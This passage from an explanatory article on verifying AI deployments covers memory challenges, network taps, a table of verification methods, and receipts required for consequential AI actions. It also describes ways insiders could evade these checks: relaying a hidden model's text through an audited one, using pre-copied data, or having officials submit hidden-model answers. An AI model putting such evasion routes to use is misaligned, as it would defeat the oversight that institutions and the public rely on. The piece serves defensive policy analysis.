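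The operator could keep a copy of the random data on another machine and fetch the answer from there, so the verifier measures how long the answer takes. According to Cankaya, a server takes roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds to read its own memory, and one to two microseconds to fetch data from another server's memory. Timing noise on a well-tuned connection is mostly below 80 nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a verifier can tell over a network which of two servers' memory the data came from.

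A busy server also needs free memory for its users' conversations, and the amount changes constantly. The verifier could stop the service and fill all the memory and storage, which would erase any hidden model. Cankaya estimates this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of machines and hours for their storage drives. With the network tap in place, the operator would then struggle to bring a large model back in. But memory challenges can't detect a hidden service that uses the audited weights without their filters, because the memory contains exactly the weights it should.

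Nobody has yet put these methods together into a working system:

| Method | Built or tested | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps at stock exchanges and telephone companies | A tested version that rival states could both rely on |
| Exact recomputation | Qwen3 4B | Efficient recomputation for the largest models |
| Sealed evaluation computers | Comparable systems for inspecting nuclear warheads | A system for AI models |
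| Memory challenges | Methods for single devices, and early experiments in wiping memory | Distinguishing one server's memory from another's |
| Current sensors | One H200 with a small model | Tests on many chips and with different weights |
| Full resource accounting | Unpublished work in progress when Cankaya wrote | A published method |

### Requiring receipts for consequential actions

Another approach is to limit what a hidden model can do instead of trying to find it. An AI system that helps someone govern, investigate or fight needs access to databases and tools, and the institutions that control them could refuse any AI request that lacks a receipt from an audited model.

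Suppose a tax agency receives an automated request for a citizen's records. Its software checks that the receipt is genuine, recent and for this exact request, and that the model's hash is on a published list. A shadow deployment can't produce such a receipt, so the agency refuses its requests. The check works wherever the hidden server is, because the agency doesn't need to know that it exists.

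Insiders could get around the rule by giving the hidden model's text to the audited model and asking it to repeat it word for word. The receipt would be genuine even though another model wrote the answer. To prevent this, the agency has to examine the prompt as well as the answer, and accept only prompts built from an approved template. Insiders could also use data they had copied before the rule began, or pressure the agency into adding their model to its list. Changes to the list should therefore need approval from several independent bodies and appear in a transparency log.

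A person with the right authority could also read the hidden model's answer and submit it as their own decision. No receipt system can prevent this without stopping people from making decisions themselves. However, this method is slow. An official who approved one action every two minutes for eight hours would approve 240 a day, while the 100 hidden chips could run 2,000 agents around the clock. To go faster, the insiders would have to recruit more officials, any of whom could refuse or report them. This restores some of the need for cooperation that Davidson and colleagues fear AI will remove.

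The rule does not cover private advice. A leader can ask a hidden model how to divide opponents, time an emergency decree or word a speech without needing a database or any agency's permission. The model can work from public information and whatever the leader types in, and nobody else has to see its answer. The people most likely to expose this use are those who installed the server, maintain it or saw someone using it, so protecting staff who report a shadow deployment may do more to counter it than any hardware check.
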